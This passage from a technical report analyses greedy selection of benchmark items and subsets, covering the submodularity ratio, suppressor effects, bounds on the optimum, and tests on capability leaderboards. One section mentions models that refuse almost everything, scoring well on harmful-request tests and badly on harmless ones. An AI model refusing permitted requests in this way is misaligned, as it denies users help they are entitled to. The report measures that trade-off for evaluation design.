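Greedy selection may still lose little when the guarantee is weak. Suppose the pool has a third item, scored as 0.65 × caution + error. With k = 2, greedy selection takes item 3 and then item 1, for an R² of 0.564, while the best pair (items 1 and 2) reaches 0.597. Here γ is 0.53, which guarantees only 41% of the best pair's R², but greedy selection achieves 94.5% of it.

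Errors shared by several items also act as a second factor. If a judge model tends to mark long answers as unsafe, every item's scores contain some of that bias. Two items that are equally biased and track the target equally well are merely redundant, as in the first row of the table, but an item that mostly reflects answer length becomes a suppressor for the others.

The effect is strongest when the target is the difference between two similar scores. Some bias tests, for example, send a model the same request with two different names and compare the responses. The two scores may be almost perfectly correlated across models, but the target is the gap between them.

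Johnson and colleagues repeat an example of this kind from a textbook by Alan Miller. The target is exactly X₁ − X₂, and the correlation between X₁ and X₂ exceeds 0.99999. A third variable, X₃, has a correlation of 0.447 with the target, so greedy selection takes it first and reaches an R² of 0.2. Adding X₁ or X₂ next raises R² by less than 0.00001. A tester who stops when gains become negligible will stop here, although X₁ and X₂ together predict the target perfectly.

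### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

This problem may arise in safety evaluations that include both harmful and harmless requests. A model that refuses almost everything scores well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones, so the two scores can be negatively correlated even though a good model should do well on both. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 when comparing OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, with two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

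Consider a constructed example with a correlation of −0.8. X₁ is the standardized score for refusing harmful requests, X₂ is the standardized score for answering harmless ones, and the aggregate is their sum, rescaled to variance 1. The variance of X₁ + X₂ is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, so each score's correlation with the aggregate is

b = (1 − 0.8) / √0.4 = 0.316

Each score alone explains 10% of the variance in the aggregate, but together they explain all of it. The general tendency to refuse accounts for most of the variance in each score, but it cancels when the two are added.

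Now add a third item, X₃, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the aggregate and an error that is independent of X₁ and X₂. It might be a prompt that tests both skills at once. With k = 2, the selection goes as follows:

| Selected items | R² |
|---|---|
| X₁ or X₂ | 0.10 |
| X₃ (greedy, first pick) | 0.25 |
| X₃ and X₁ (greedy, second pick) | 0.31 |
| X₁ and X₂ (best pair) | 1.00 |

Greedy selection ends with 31% of the optimum. The submodularity ratio γ is lowest once X₃ has been selected. Adding X₁ or X₂ alone then gains 0.058, while adding both gains 0.75, so γ = 0.115/0.75 = 0.154. This guarantees at least 1 − e^(−0.154), or 14%, of the optimum. The low γ reflects a real failure of the greedy procedure, though the result is better than the guaranteed minimum.

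A third pick would reveal the problem by adding the missing score, which raises R² by 0.69 after gains of 0.25 and 0.06. Such a jump is direct evidence of increasing returns, so continuing the selection for a few picks beyond the planned size is worthwhile.

Testing pairs of items at each step would also find the right combination here. This is feasible even for individual items, since HarmBench's 400 items form only 79,800 pairs. But pairs are not always enough. Johnson and colleagues construct a target that is the sum of p variables whose large errors cancel only when all p are present, so R² stays near 0 until the last variable is added, when it reaches 1.

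The result for refusal and compliance also depends on how the aggregate weights them. If compliance gets w times the weight of refusal and their correlation is −0.8, the initial ratio for the pair is below 1 only when w is between 0.5 and 2. When w is below 0.5, refusal dominates the aggregate and compliance correlates negatively with it, so compliance is a redundant measure of refusal with the sign reversed. Greedy selection may therefore be easier on a suite with many tests of harmful requests and only one of over-refusal than on a balanced suite, though the balanced suite is arguably the better measure of safety.

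Changing the objective can also help. If the tester treats X₁ and X₂ as separate targets and adds their R² values, X₁ scores 1.64, because it explains all of itself and 64% of X₂. X₃ scores only 0.05. Greedy selection then picks X₁ and X₂ (in either order), which is also the best pair for the aggregate.

### Several targets

Summing over targets doesn't remove the problem in general. Smola proves that explained variance is not submodular with an example of five benchmarks built from independent variables u, v, ε₃, ε₄ and ε₅, each with variance 1:

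- z₁ = u
- z₂ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·v
- zᵢ = βv + √(1 − β²)·εᵢ for i = 3, 4, 5

Take ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.9. As a first pick, benchmark 1 explains itself and 64% of benchmark 2, so its gain is 1 + ρ² = 1.64. Now suppose that benchmark 2 has already been selected. It explains 64% of benchmark 1, which leaves 0.36 to gain there. But with both scores available, the regression can subtract u from benchmark 2 and recover v, which raises the R² for each of the other three benchmarks from 0.29 to 0.81. The gain from adding benchmark 1 is now

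1 − ρ² + 3ρ²β² = 0.36 + 1.56 = 1.92

The gain has grown from 1.64 to 1.92, which violates diminishing returns, but greedy selection loses little in practice. With k = 2, it picks one of the last three benchmarks and then benchmark 2, which together explain 4.25 out of 5 units of variance. The best pair, benchmarks 1 and 2, explains 4.43. The average R² on the three unselected benchmarks is 0.75 for the greedy pair and 0.81 for the best pair.

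Such violations also occur in real capability scores. Smola checked how each remaining candidate's gain changed after every greedy pick. The gain grew in 10% of cases on MMLU and 14% on BenchPress, a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks compiled from papers and model cards. These figures give the frequency of violations but not their size, so they don't determine γ.

Facility location has no such violations, but the version Smola recommends ignores negative correlations. It measures similarity by the correlation itself and replaces negative values with zero. If refusal and compliance scores had a correlation of −0.8, the refusal score would get no credit for predicting compliance, although it explains 64% of the variance. Using squared correlations would count that predictive value and keep the 63% guarantee. Smola found the two versions practically indistinguishable on capability benchmarks,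 but that finding may not carry over to suites that test both refusal and over-refusal.

### A conflicting claim about submodularity

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, claims that a very similar objective is submodular and therefore has the 63% guarantee. Wang represents each benchmark by a vector of loadings, so that the inner product of two vectors is the correlation between their benchmarks. Coverage is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies in the space spanned by the selected ones.

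The squared length of a benchmark's projection onto the space spanned by the selected benchmarks equals the R² with which they predict that benchmark. Coverage is therefore explained variance divided by the number of benchmarks, and Smola's example contradicts the theorem.

The error is in the formula for the gain from adding a benchmark. Wang equates this gain with the squared length of the part of the new benchmark's vector that lies outside the space spanned by the benchmarks already selected, divided by the total number of benchmarks. This counts what the new benchmark adds to the prediction of itself but omits what it adds to the prediction of the others. An example with two benchmarks whose correlation is r shows the error. Before the division, the formula gives gains of 1 and 1 − r², which sum to 2 − r². The gains must sum to 2, because two selected benchmarks explain themselves completely.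 The correct gains are 1 + r² and 1 − r².

An appendix gives another proof, which assumes that the squared length of any fixed vector's projection has diminishing returns. For a vector of length 1, this squared length is the R² for a single target, so the three-variable example in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* is a counterexample. Wang cites Das and Kempe for the assumption, but they describe R² as submodular only when there are no suppressors.

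The theorem also fails under another reading of the definition. In a formula for practitioners, Wang uses the columns of the correlation matrix as the loading vectors, which gives a slightly different objective. On the same five benchmarks, selecting benchmark 2 first still raises the gain from benchmark 1, from 1.78 to 1.84. *Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2016), which studies how to choose the columns that best explain a whole matrix, states that this type of objective is "not submodular, or even subadditive". Subadditive means that the value of two sets together is never more than the sum of their separate values.

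The same theorem in Wang's paper limits how many benchmarks are needed for a given coverage. For a suite of 12 benchmarks with an effective dimensionality of 4.80 (a measure of how many independent directions the scores vary in), the limit is five benchmarks for 90% coverage. But the paper reports that greedy selection reached 90% with seven. That measured result doesn't depend on the theorem, so it still stands, but the objective has only the weaker guarantee that depends on γ.

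## The ratio computed, and greedy selection compared with exhaustive search

Two studies computed γ on real data and found the true optimum by trying every subset. In both, greedy selection came much closer to the optimum than γ guarantees. No published study appears to have done this for safety scores, so the evidence comes from economic data and capability benchmarks.

### Housing prices and life expectancy

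Das and Kempe limited their pools to at most 30 features and selected k = 2 to 8 of them, so that exhaustive search was feasible. The features correspond to test items. The Boston housing data have 15 features, such as crime and property tax rates, for 516 observations, and the target is the house price. The World Bank data have 29 development indicators for 65 countries, and the target is life expectancy. A synthetic data set has 100 data points, 29 features with correlations of 0.6, and a target that depends on all the features.

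Greedy selection was optimal or nearly optimal on all three. Orthogonal matching pursuit did slightly worse, followed by the lasso, a regression that penalises large weights and so sets many of them to zero. Taking the features with the highest individual correlations did worst. On the real data γ was above 0.2 but mostly below 0.4, and a γ of 0.4 guarantees only 33% of the optimum.

The eigenvalue bound was weaker still. On average, γ was almost five times the smallest eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix. On the synthetic data, that eigenvalue was about 0.11, which guarantees greedy selection 10% of the optimum, while γ was close to 1, which guarantees 63%.

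Much of the eigenvalue bound's weakness on the synthetic data comes from having few data points. If every pair of features has a true correlation of 0.6, the true smallest eigenvalue is 0.4. Estimating the correlations of 29 features from 100 data points gives a lower smallest eigenvalue, roughly the value Das and Kempe found. The problem is worse for a score matrix with many items and few models.

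Das and Kempe's data support the claim that γ gives a less pessimistic bound than eigenvalues do. Their conclusion is broader, that γ better predicts the performance of greedy algorithms. But greedy selection never failed on these data sets, so the results can't show whether a low γ predicts failure.

### Ignoring groups that can add little

To narrow the gap between the 33% guarantee and the near-optimal results, Das and Kempe recomputed γ without the groups of features that could raise the current R² by at most 20%. This pruned ratio was much higher:

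| Features selected (k) | Boston housing | World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 1.54 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 1.74 | 1.40 |

Pruning is valid because the proof uses the ratio for only one group at each step, the members of the best set that greedy selection hasn't picked yet. If at some step adding this group would raise the current R² by at most 20%, the optimum is at most 1.2 times the current R², so the greedy set has already reached at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of the optimum. If the group would raise R² by more than 20% at every step, the pruned ratio always applies to it, and the usual proof holds with the higher value.

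The resulting guarantee is the smaller of 83% and 1 − e^(−γ), with the pruned ratio in place of γ. It is 56% of the optimum for the World Bank data with k = 5 and 82% for the Boston data with k = 8. A pruned ratio of 0.8 guarantees about 55% of the optimum, not 80%.

Values above 1 look like a mistake, because a group with a single feature always has a ratio of 1. Das and Kempe seem to have evaluated only groups of exactly k features. Such groups are enough for the proof. If fewer than k members of the best set are missing, any other features can be added to them to make a group of k, and this cannot reduce their joint gain.

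Part of the improvement comes from the targets being easy to predict. Adolescent birth rate alone is a good predictor of life expectancy, so once it is selected, few groups can raise R² by another 20%. When R² exceeds 0.83, no group can, since R² can't exceed 1. Pruning helps most when greedy selection has already found a good predictor, so it helps least for targets that are difficult to predict.

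### Benchmark scores

Smola made similar calculations for explained variance on four tables of benchmark scores, including MMLU and BenchPress, which appeared earlier. The other two are MTEB, a set of tasks for models that turn text into vectors (text-embedding models), and MERGED, which pools benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Smola repeated each calculation for 50 random choices of the models used to estimate the correlations, and the table gives the averages for k = 2.

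| Score matrix | Models | Benchmarks | γ | Guarantee | Gains that grow after a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,452 | 57 | 0.91 | 60% | 10% |
| MTEB | 263 | 56 | 0.82 | 56% | 13% |
| MERGED | 118 | 114 | 0.76 | 53% | 13% |
| BenchPress | 83 | 49 | 0.71 | 51% | 14% |

The guarantee was only 40% on one of the BenchPress samples. These percentages use the exponential formula. The sharper formula for k = 2, 1 − (1 − γ/2)², gives about 58% for BenchPress and 70% for MMLU.

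Smola then compared greedy selection with the best possible set of three benchmarks. Averaged over the samples, greedy selection reached at least 97.7% of the best explained variance on each of the four tables. For facility location, the corresponding figure was 98.8%, and the worst single sample reached 96.1%.

The γ values are for suites of two benchmarks, but the exhaustive search is for suites of three. Greedy sets are nested, so increasing k means taking the minimum that defines γ over more groups, which cannot raise γ. The guarantees for three benchmarks are therefore no better than those for two, and the gap between guarantee and performance is at least as wide as it appears in the table.

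These percentages apply to explained variance F. The guaranteed share is smaller for the average R² of the unselected benchmarks, which is (F − k)/(N − k). In BenchPress with k = 5, for example, the five benchmarks that greedy selection picks would predict the other 44 with an average R² of 0.756 if the estimated correlations were exact. That corresponds to F = 5 + 44 × 0.756 = 38.3.

If 38.3 were the best possible value and the 51% guarantee also held for five benchmarks, greedy selection would reach an F of at least 19.5. This corresponds to an average R² of (19.5 − 5)/44 = 0.33 on the unselected benchmarks, which is 44% of the best average rather than 51%.

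The guarantee isn't needed here, because F can't exceed 49, the number of benchmarks. The greedy value of 38.3 is therefore at least 78% of the optimum, whatever γ is.

### Computing γ costs more than finding the optimum

The definition of γ ranges over every subset L of the greedy selection and every group S of up to k other items. For the World Bank data with k = 8, there are 312 million such pairs even when counting only those where S has exactly eight features. Restricting L to the sets that greedy selection passes through, as the proof allows, reduces the number to 13.8 million.

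But there are only 4.3 million sets of eight features, and finding the best one takes one regression per set. Computing γ exactly already includes all of these regressions, in the case where L is empty. It therefore also finds the best set, which can be compared directly with the greedy one.

An exact γ is useful for studying why greedy selection works, but it is an indirect way to check a particular selection. The guarantee is useful in practice only if a lower bound on γ can be found without examining every group.

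General results suggest that γ is hard to compute. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) shows that no algorithm that only evaluates the objective on chosen sets can always compute γ in polynomial time. The proof uses two functions that have different ratios but that a polynomial number of evaluations can't distinguish. This doesn't rule out a shortcut for R², where an algorithm can also use the correlations, but no known shortcut works for every correlation matrix.

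### Why sampling doesn't give a guarantee

The lowest ratio in a random sample of groups is faster to compute than γ, but it can only equal or overstate γ, because γ is the minimum over all groups. A guarantee based on an overstated γ may be false.

A single pair of items can cause this. Suppose one pair in a pool of 400 items has a ratio of 0.154, like the refusal and over-refusal scores in the earlier example, and every other pair has a ratio of at least 1. There are 79,800 pairs, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 1.3% chance of including that pair. Otherwise, the guarantee estimated from the sample is 63%, while the guarantee from the true γ is at most 14%.

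In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, using greedy search to choose which short instructions to combine into a prompt. They estimate γ at about 1 from sampled pairs and infer that their results are nearly as tight as for a submodular objective.

They also acknowledge that the sample may miss rarer, worse pairs and that, if the estimate is wrong, it is therefore too high. Their objective isn't monotone, because adding an instruction can make a prompt worse, so the standard guarantee would not apply even if γ were exactly 1.

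Sampling can show that the guarantee is weak but not that it is strong. If one sampled group has a ratio of 0.2, then γ is at most 0.2, whatever the ratios of the other groups.

### When items outnumber models

The smallest eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix is a valid lower bound on γ and takes well under a second to compute for a few hundred items. The bound is useless when there are more items than models.

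Suppose 77 models, about as many as in the HELM Safety data, were scored on HarmBench's 400 items. Each item's column of scores sums to zero after standardization, so at most 76 columns can be linearly independent. The 400 × 400 correlation matrix then has at least 324 zero eigenvalues, so the lower bound on γ and the resulting guarantee are both 0.

The bound based on groups of 2k items avoids this problem in principle, since small groups can be linearly independent even when the full set isn't. But with pass-or-fail scores, small groups are often dependent too. Suppose that only model A fails the first item, only model B fails the second, and exactly A and B fail the third. The third column of failures is the sum of the other two, so the smallest eigenvalue for these three items is zero. The eigenvalue bound is then zero for every suite of two or more items. Such triples are likely on a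 safety benchmark where most models pass nearly every item.

γ itself may still be well above zero, as in the earlier case of an exact copy of an item.

Das and Kempe also describe a way to bound the eigenvalue for small groups when only a few eigenvalues of the full matrix are tiny. A tiny eigenvalue matters for a group of 2k items only if some combination of 2k items can come close to its eigenvector. Their method searches the space spanned by the eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues and measures how close such a combination can get. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of these eigenvectors, so it might be practical for a table of benchmarks with one or two near-dependencies, but not for an item table with 324 zero eigenvalues.

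### Newer ways to bound γ

Deza and Hall (2025), in *Sum of Squares Submodularity*, propose a systematic method for deriving lower bounds on γ. They write the objective as a polynomial with one variable per item, equal to 1 if the item is in the set and 0 otherwise. They then try to write certain combinations of its derivatives as sums of squares. A sum of squares can't be negative, so finding one proves an inequality for all sets at once. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

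Unlike sampling, the method provides a certificate, but it applies only to small pools. The amount of computation depends on the number of items and on a parameter t, which limits the degree of the polynomials that are squared. On a laptop, a test problem with 15 items took 0.8 seconds for t = 1, 90 seconds for t = 2 and about nine hours for t = 3.

R² regression is a particularly difficult case for this method, which is better suited to objectives with a short formula. The polynomial for R² generally contains a term for every subset, so writing it down for 20 items requires computing R² for about a million sets, which is enough to find the optimum directly. Deza and Hall also prove that certifying submodularity for a polynomial of degree d requires t to be at least (d − 2)/2. With 20 items the degree is generally 20, so t must be at least 9, but their timings for 20 items stop at t = 2.

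*Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (2022) studies which neurons to keep when shrinking a neural network. This is also a problem of reconstructing many targets from a few columns. Like the eigenvalue bound, one of the paper's lower bounds on γ falls to zero when 2k columns are linearly dependent, but another can stay positive.

The paper's example of this requires the rows of the target table to be linearly independent. In a score matrix the rows are models, so this condition requires at least as many targets as models, which excludes a single aggregate score. It also excludes standardized targets, because the rows of a standardized table sum to zero. The paper leaves open whether realistic assumptions could give tighter bounds.

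### Bounding the optimum without γ

To certify how close a greedy set is to the best possible set, we only need an upper limit on the best set's score, and γ is one way to get it. For a single target, the R² of a regression on the whole pool is also an upper limit, since no subset can predict better. This limit is useful when the target comes from outside the pool, such as the result of a later red-team exercise, and there are more models than items. If the target is the average of the items in the pool, the limit is 1, the highest value R² can take.

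Explained variance has a better limit. The leading principal components of a table are the weighted sums of its columns that explain the most variance. No k benchmarks can explain more than the first k components do, so F is at most the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. This limit holds even when columns outnumber models, and it takes a fraction of a second to compute.

Smola's figures for MTEB imply that greedy selection of five tasks reaches about 96% of the optimum or more. Six components are needed to explain 90% of the variance, so five components, and therefore any five tasks, explain less than 90% of 56 units, or 50.4. The five tasks that greedy selection picks would predict the other 51 with an average R² of 0.849 if the estimated correlations were exact, which gives F = 48.3. After subtracting the five selected tasks from both values, the figure is 95%.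 The calculation is approximate because the two inputs come from slightly different samples of models, but it gives a far stronger result than any value of γ could give in advance.

### A procedure for checking a selection

A tester who wants to know whether a greedy suite is close to the best of its size could proceed as follows.

1. Drop items on which all models score the same, and keep only one of any set of items with identical scores. Run greedy selection for a few picks beyond the planned size and look for a sudden large gain.

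2. Divide the greedy value by the lowest available upper limit on the optimum. For a single target this is 1 or the R² of the whole pool, and for explained variance it is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, with k subtracted from both values. If the result is high enough, no further check is necessary.

3. If it isn't, count the subsets of size k. A few million regressions are easy, and searching them all gives the optimum itself. Shortlisting the items with the highest individual correlations makes the search cheaper but may discard suppressors, so the result then applies only to the shortlist.

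4. If there are too many subsets but models greatly outnumber items, use the smallest eigenvalue in place of γ in the bound computed after the run. For example, suppose that ten items reach an R² of 0.60, the ten largest remaining gains are 0.002 each, and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1. The optimum is then at most 0.60 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.80, so the greedy set reaches at least 75% of it.

5. For a large pool of items and few models, test every pair of remaining items after each pick. With 400 items and ten picks, this takes fewer than 800,000 regressions. A pair with a large joint gain is worth adding to the suite. If no such pair turns up, larger combinations may still exist, so the tester should report the selection as uncertified instead of quoting a sampled γ.

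## Tests on capability leaderboards with held-out models

A greedy set can be close to the best of its size on one score matrix and still predict other models' scores badly, because the selection relies on correlations estimated from a limited sample of models. Researchers therefore split the models at random, select items or benchmarks using one part, and predict the scores of the held-out models. The largest such tests use capability leaderboards, which measure knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar abilities, not safety. These tests are also fairly easy because the held-out models come from the same period as the others and often from the same families.

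### Smola's comparison of seven selectors

Smola compared seven ways of selecting benchmarks on 11 score matrices. Four are MMLU, MTEB, MERGED and BenchPress, and the rest come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, HELM, the research group Epoch AI and a later version of MTEB. Some of the matrices share benchmarks or models, so the 11 tests are not independent.

For each matrix, Smola divided the models at random into ten groups and held out each group in turn, using five different divisions for a total of 50 splits. In each split, all the selectors that use correlations worked from the same estimates. The same linear regression method then predicted the held-out models' scores on the unselected benchmarks for every selector, so any difference in R² reflects the choice of benchmarks. R² here pools the errors over all held-out models and unselected benchmarks, and it is negative if the predictions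 are worse than guessing the training models' average.

Smola selected benchmarks greedily using each of four criteria. Explained variance and facility location rate benchmarks by how well they predict the others. Entropy and mutual information, which come from sensor placement, rate benchmarks by how much information their scores carry. The other three selectors are simpler. "Hub" takes the k benchmarks with the highest average absolute correlation with the rest, another takes the benchmarks that best span the leading principal components, and the last chooses at random.

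### Entropy and mutual information

If r_ij is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, Smola's version of facility location gives a selected set A the value

F_FL(A) = Σ_j max_{i in A} max(r_ij, 0)

Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are jointly. For normally distributed scores and a fixed number of benchmarks, maximising it means maximising

F_H(A) = log det C_A

where C_A is the correlation matrix of the selected benchmarks. Adding benchmark j multiplies this determinant by 1 − R²(j | A), so greedy selection always takes the benchmark that the selected ones predict worst. A benchmark that correlates with nothing else is therefore an attractive pick, though it predicts no score but its own.

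Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones. If B is the set of unselected benchmarks, it is

F_MI(A) = ½ log (det C_A · det C_B / det C)

For a single benchmark j, this equals −½ log(1 − R²(j | rest)), where R²(j | rest) is the share of j's variance that all the other benchmarks jointly explain. The first pick is therefore the benchmark that the others predict best, but the tester needs a benchmark that predicts the others.

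Smola illustrates the difference with an invented suite of seven benchmarks. Three are chemistry subjects that almost duplicate each other. Two more correlate only weakly with chemistry, another is roughly the average of those two, and the last is an outlier unrelated to the rest. Explained variance and facility location both pick a chemistry subject and then the average, which together represent every benchmark except the outlier. Entropy picks a chemistry subject and then the outlier. Mutual information picks the average first, and its third pick is a second chemistry subject. The remaining chemistry subject predicts that third pick well, but the pick adds almost no information beyond the first chemistry subject.

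The same thing happened on MERGED. In 48 of 50 splits, selection by mutual information first picked the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. The other benchmarks jointly predict this score with an estimated R² of 0.95, but this score predicts the other benchmarks with an R² of only 0.170. MMLU's astronomy subject, the usual first pick by explained variance, predicts the others with an R² of 0.533.

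Estimation error adds to the problem, because R²(j | rest) depends on the inverse of the full correlation matrix. The smallest eigenvalues dominate that inverse, and they are the hardest to estimate from a small sample of models. But estimation error can't be the whole explanation, because mutual information also does significantly worse than facility location on MMLU, where the table has thousands of models and no missing scores. Poor optimisation doesn't explain it either. Smola tried a randomised greedy procedure that has a constant-factor guarantee for mutual information, and the sets it chose predicted no better.

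Entropy and mutual information are both submodular, while explained variance is not. Submodularity makes an objective easier to maximise, but that is of little use if the objective doesn't measure how well the suite predicts. The standard 63% guarantee also requires a non-decreasing objective, and neither entropy nor mutual information qualifies. Adding a benchmark never raises the entropy objective F_H, and mutual information is zero both when nothing is selected and when everything is.

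The table gives the average R² on held-out models over the 50 splits.

| Matrix | k | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.832 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| | 5 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| | 10 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.911 |
| MTEB | 1 | 0.659 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.502 |
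| | 5 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| | 10 | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.784 |
| MERGED | 1 | 0.317 | 0.490 | 0.084 | 0.490 | 0.260 |
| | 5 | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| | 10 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.528 | 0.549 | 0.604 |

Smola tested 32 combinations of matrix and k (k = 3, 5 or 10). Facility location significantly beat mutual information in 15 of them and entropy in 15, and was never significantly worse than either. On BenchPress, which has too few shared scores to estimate the correlations well, no selector significantly beat random choice.

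The first version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it had beaten entropy for small k. That result came from rounding errors, which determined entropy's first pick because entropy gives every benchmark the same value before any is selected. The revised version breaks the tie by explained variance. Entropy's first pick then has an R² on MMLU 0.027 higher than mutual information's, and Smola withdrew the recommendation.

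### A better guarantee or a better objective

Greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best facility location value whatever the correlations are, but that value is only a rough substitute for predictive accuracy. Explained variance is exactly what a tester who predicts by linear regression wants to maximise, at least on the estimated correlations, but the guarantee for greedy selection then depends on γ.

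Selecting by explained variance and selecting by facility location give nearly the same R² on held-out models. Explained variance had a significantly higher R² in 6 of the 32 combinations, by at most 0.005, and never a significantly lower one. With five MMLU subjects, its R² was higher in all 50 splits, but by only 0.001. The larger gaps in the table, 0.023 on MTEB in favour of explained variance and 0.022 on MERGED in favour of facility location, are not statistically significant.

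The selections on MMLU suggest why. Facility location picked the same five subjects in every split. Professional psychology was the best stand-in for 27 of the other subjects, the "miscellaneous" subject for 21 and elementary mathematics for 4. The last two picks, college mathematics and abstract algebra, were not the best stand-in for any other subject and were picked only because the earlier picks covered them poorly. Explained variance chose four of the same five. When one general factor dominates the scores, the best single stand-in predicts most of what a regression on all five can predict, so an objective that ignores combinations loses little accuracy.

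This tie may not hold for a suite with strong suppressors, where two scores predict a third only in combination. Facility location can't detect such a pair, while explained variance includes the pair's full predictive value once both scores are selected.

Another weakness of facility location with plain correlations is that many weak correlations can outweigh a few strong ones. On MERGED, its first pick reached an R² of 0.317, compared with 0.490 for explained variance. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it is easy to avoid by squaring the correlations. Facility location then makes the same first pick as explained variance and keeps its guarantee.

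Its later picks also depend more on explained variance than the name suggests. Once most benchmarks have a close stand-in, two candidates that are each other's best stand-in can have exactly equal gains. Smola breaks such ties by explained variance, and on MTEB the tie-break decided at least one of the first ten picks in 46 of 50 splits. The two methods therefore perform almost equally partly because they make the same late picks.

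Greedy selection came within a few percent of the optimum for both objectives, so neither guarantee explains the results. A tester with a complete table can run greedy selection on both objectives and keep the set that better predicts held-out models' scores. The unconditional guarantee matters more under a cost limit, where explained variance has no proven approximation factor.

### Selecting prompts without any model results

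Smola's method requires a table of scores from earlier models, which a new benchmark doesn't have. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, choose individual prompts using only their text. An embedding model turns each prompt, together with its reference answer or grading data, into a vector. The similarity between two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values set to zero. Greedy facility location then picks the prompts that best represent all the others.

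The method keeps only the strongest similarities for each prompt. With tens of thousands of prompts, nearly every pair has some similarity, so without this step a few picks would seem to cover everything and the rest of the selection would be almost arbitrary. The method also sets similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so that picks from a large benchmark can't count as covering a small one.

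Yao and colleagues tested this on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks and 18 models. In each of three rounds, they used 12 models to tune how many similarities to keep and the other 6 to test predictions. The predicted score on a benchmark is the plain average over its selected prompts. The table gives the average relative error on the held-out models.

| Prompts | Overall score, random | Overall score, facility location | Capability categories, random | Capability categories, facility location |
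|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.4% | 5.0% | 21.3% | 14.1% |
| 120 | 9.1% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 13.9% |
| 160 | 8.3% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 12.7% |
| 200 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |

The category errors are averages over five areas, including coding and mathematics. They are two to three times as large as the overall errors, because overestimates in one area cancel underestimates in another when the overall score is computed. A subset that predicts the overall score to within about 5% can be much less accurate for the separate scores in a profile.

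The overall error hardly changes between 80 and 200 prompts, possibly because the prediction weights all selected prompts in a benchmark equally, although some represent many more prompts than others. If so, weighting each prompt by the number it represents, or fitting a regression on past models, might remove the bias, but adding prompts would not.

Spreading the prompts across benchmarks could account for some of the gain over random choice, but facility location still did clearly better than random when Yao and colleagues ran it without the barrier between benchmarks.

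The text was more useful than the scores when only a few models were available. When Yao and colleagues selected 80 prompts using vectors learned from the models' response patterns, the overall error was 14.1%, compared with 5.0% using the text. The learned similarities also changed considerably with the choice of training models.

Selecting prompts by ranking them individually did far worse than selecting them at random. Taking the 80 prompts whose scores correlated most strongly with the models' overall scores gave an error of 40%, and taking the 80 hardest gave 69%. Prompts selected this way tend to come mostly from a single benchmark. Using a plain average to predict the overall score exaggerates the failure, because the average score on the hardest prompts is bound to be too low. A regression could correct for that.

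Yao and colleagues also compared facility location with entropy for choosing whole MMLU subjects. With one subject, facility location reached an R² of about 0.86 and entropy about 0.61, because entropy's first pick was arbitrary in the first version of Smola's method. In Smola's revised comparison, entropy also reaches 0.860 with one subject, though facility location keeps a small lead with five and ten subjects.

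### Selecting by prediction error, disagreement or search

A tester can measure prediction error directly and add whichever benchmark lowers it most, instead of maximising an objective such as explained variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do this on a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which 2,604 scores, or 23.3%, are known. To test a candidate benchmark, they take one model and hide all its scores except those on the candidate and the benchmarks already selected. They then predict the hidden scores with a matrix completion method that assumes two underlying factors account for most of the differences between models. They repeat this for every model and add the candidate with the lowest median error. Smola points out that with a linear predictor, this rule becomes greedy selection for explained variance.

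The first five picks were the science test GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. They predict a model's known scores with a median error of 3.93 points, which rises to 4.55 if only inexpensive benchmarks are allowed. Greedy selection beat random choice at every size from one to ten benchmarks, and more exhaustive searches had almost the same error as greedy selection.

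Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that they chose and scored the benchmarks on the same table, so the 3.93 points are not an estimate for new models. The scoring also favours widely reported benchmarks, because each known score on a selected benchmark counts as a perfect prediction. Five benchmarks with scores for all 84 models would account for 420 of the 2,604 known scores, or 16%. Five random benchmarks account for only about 4%, because each has scores for about 20 models.

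These two features probably explain much of the conflict with Smola, who found no significant advantage over random choice on an earlier, smaller version of this table. Smola scored only unselected benchmarks on held-out models. This is closer to the situation of a tester who runs the selected benchmarks on a new model and needs to know how well they predict the rest.

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) selects the 100 multiple-choice questions on which models disagree most. It scores each question by taking the highest probability that any model gives to each answer option and adding these up. The score is lowest when all models give the same answer with the same confidence and highest when different models confidently choose different answers.

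The paper calls this a greedy rule, but unlike greedy selection, it ranks all questions once and ignores redundancy with those already chosen. However, if a single factor drives the scores, ranking the questions once by the right quantity is the best way to predict that factor.

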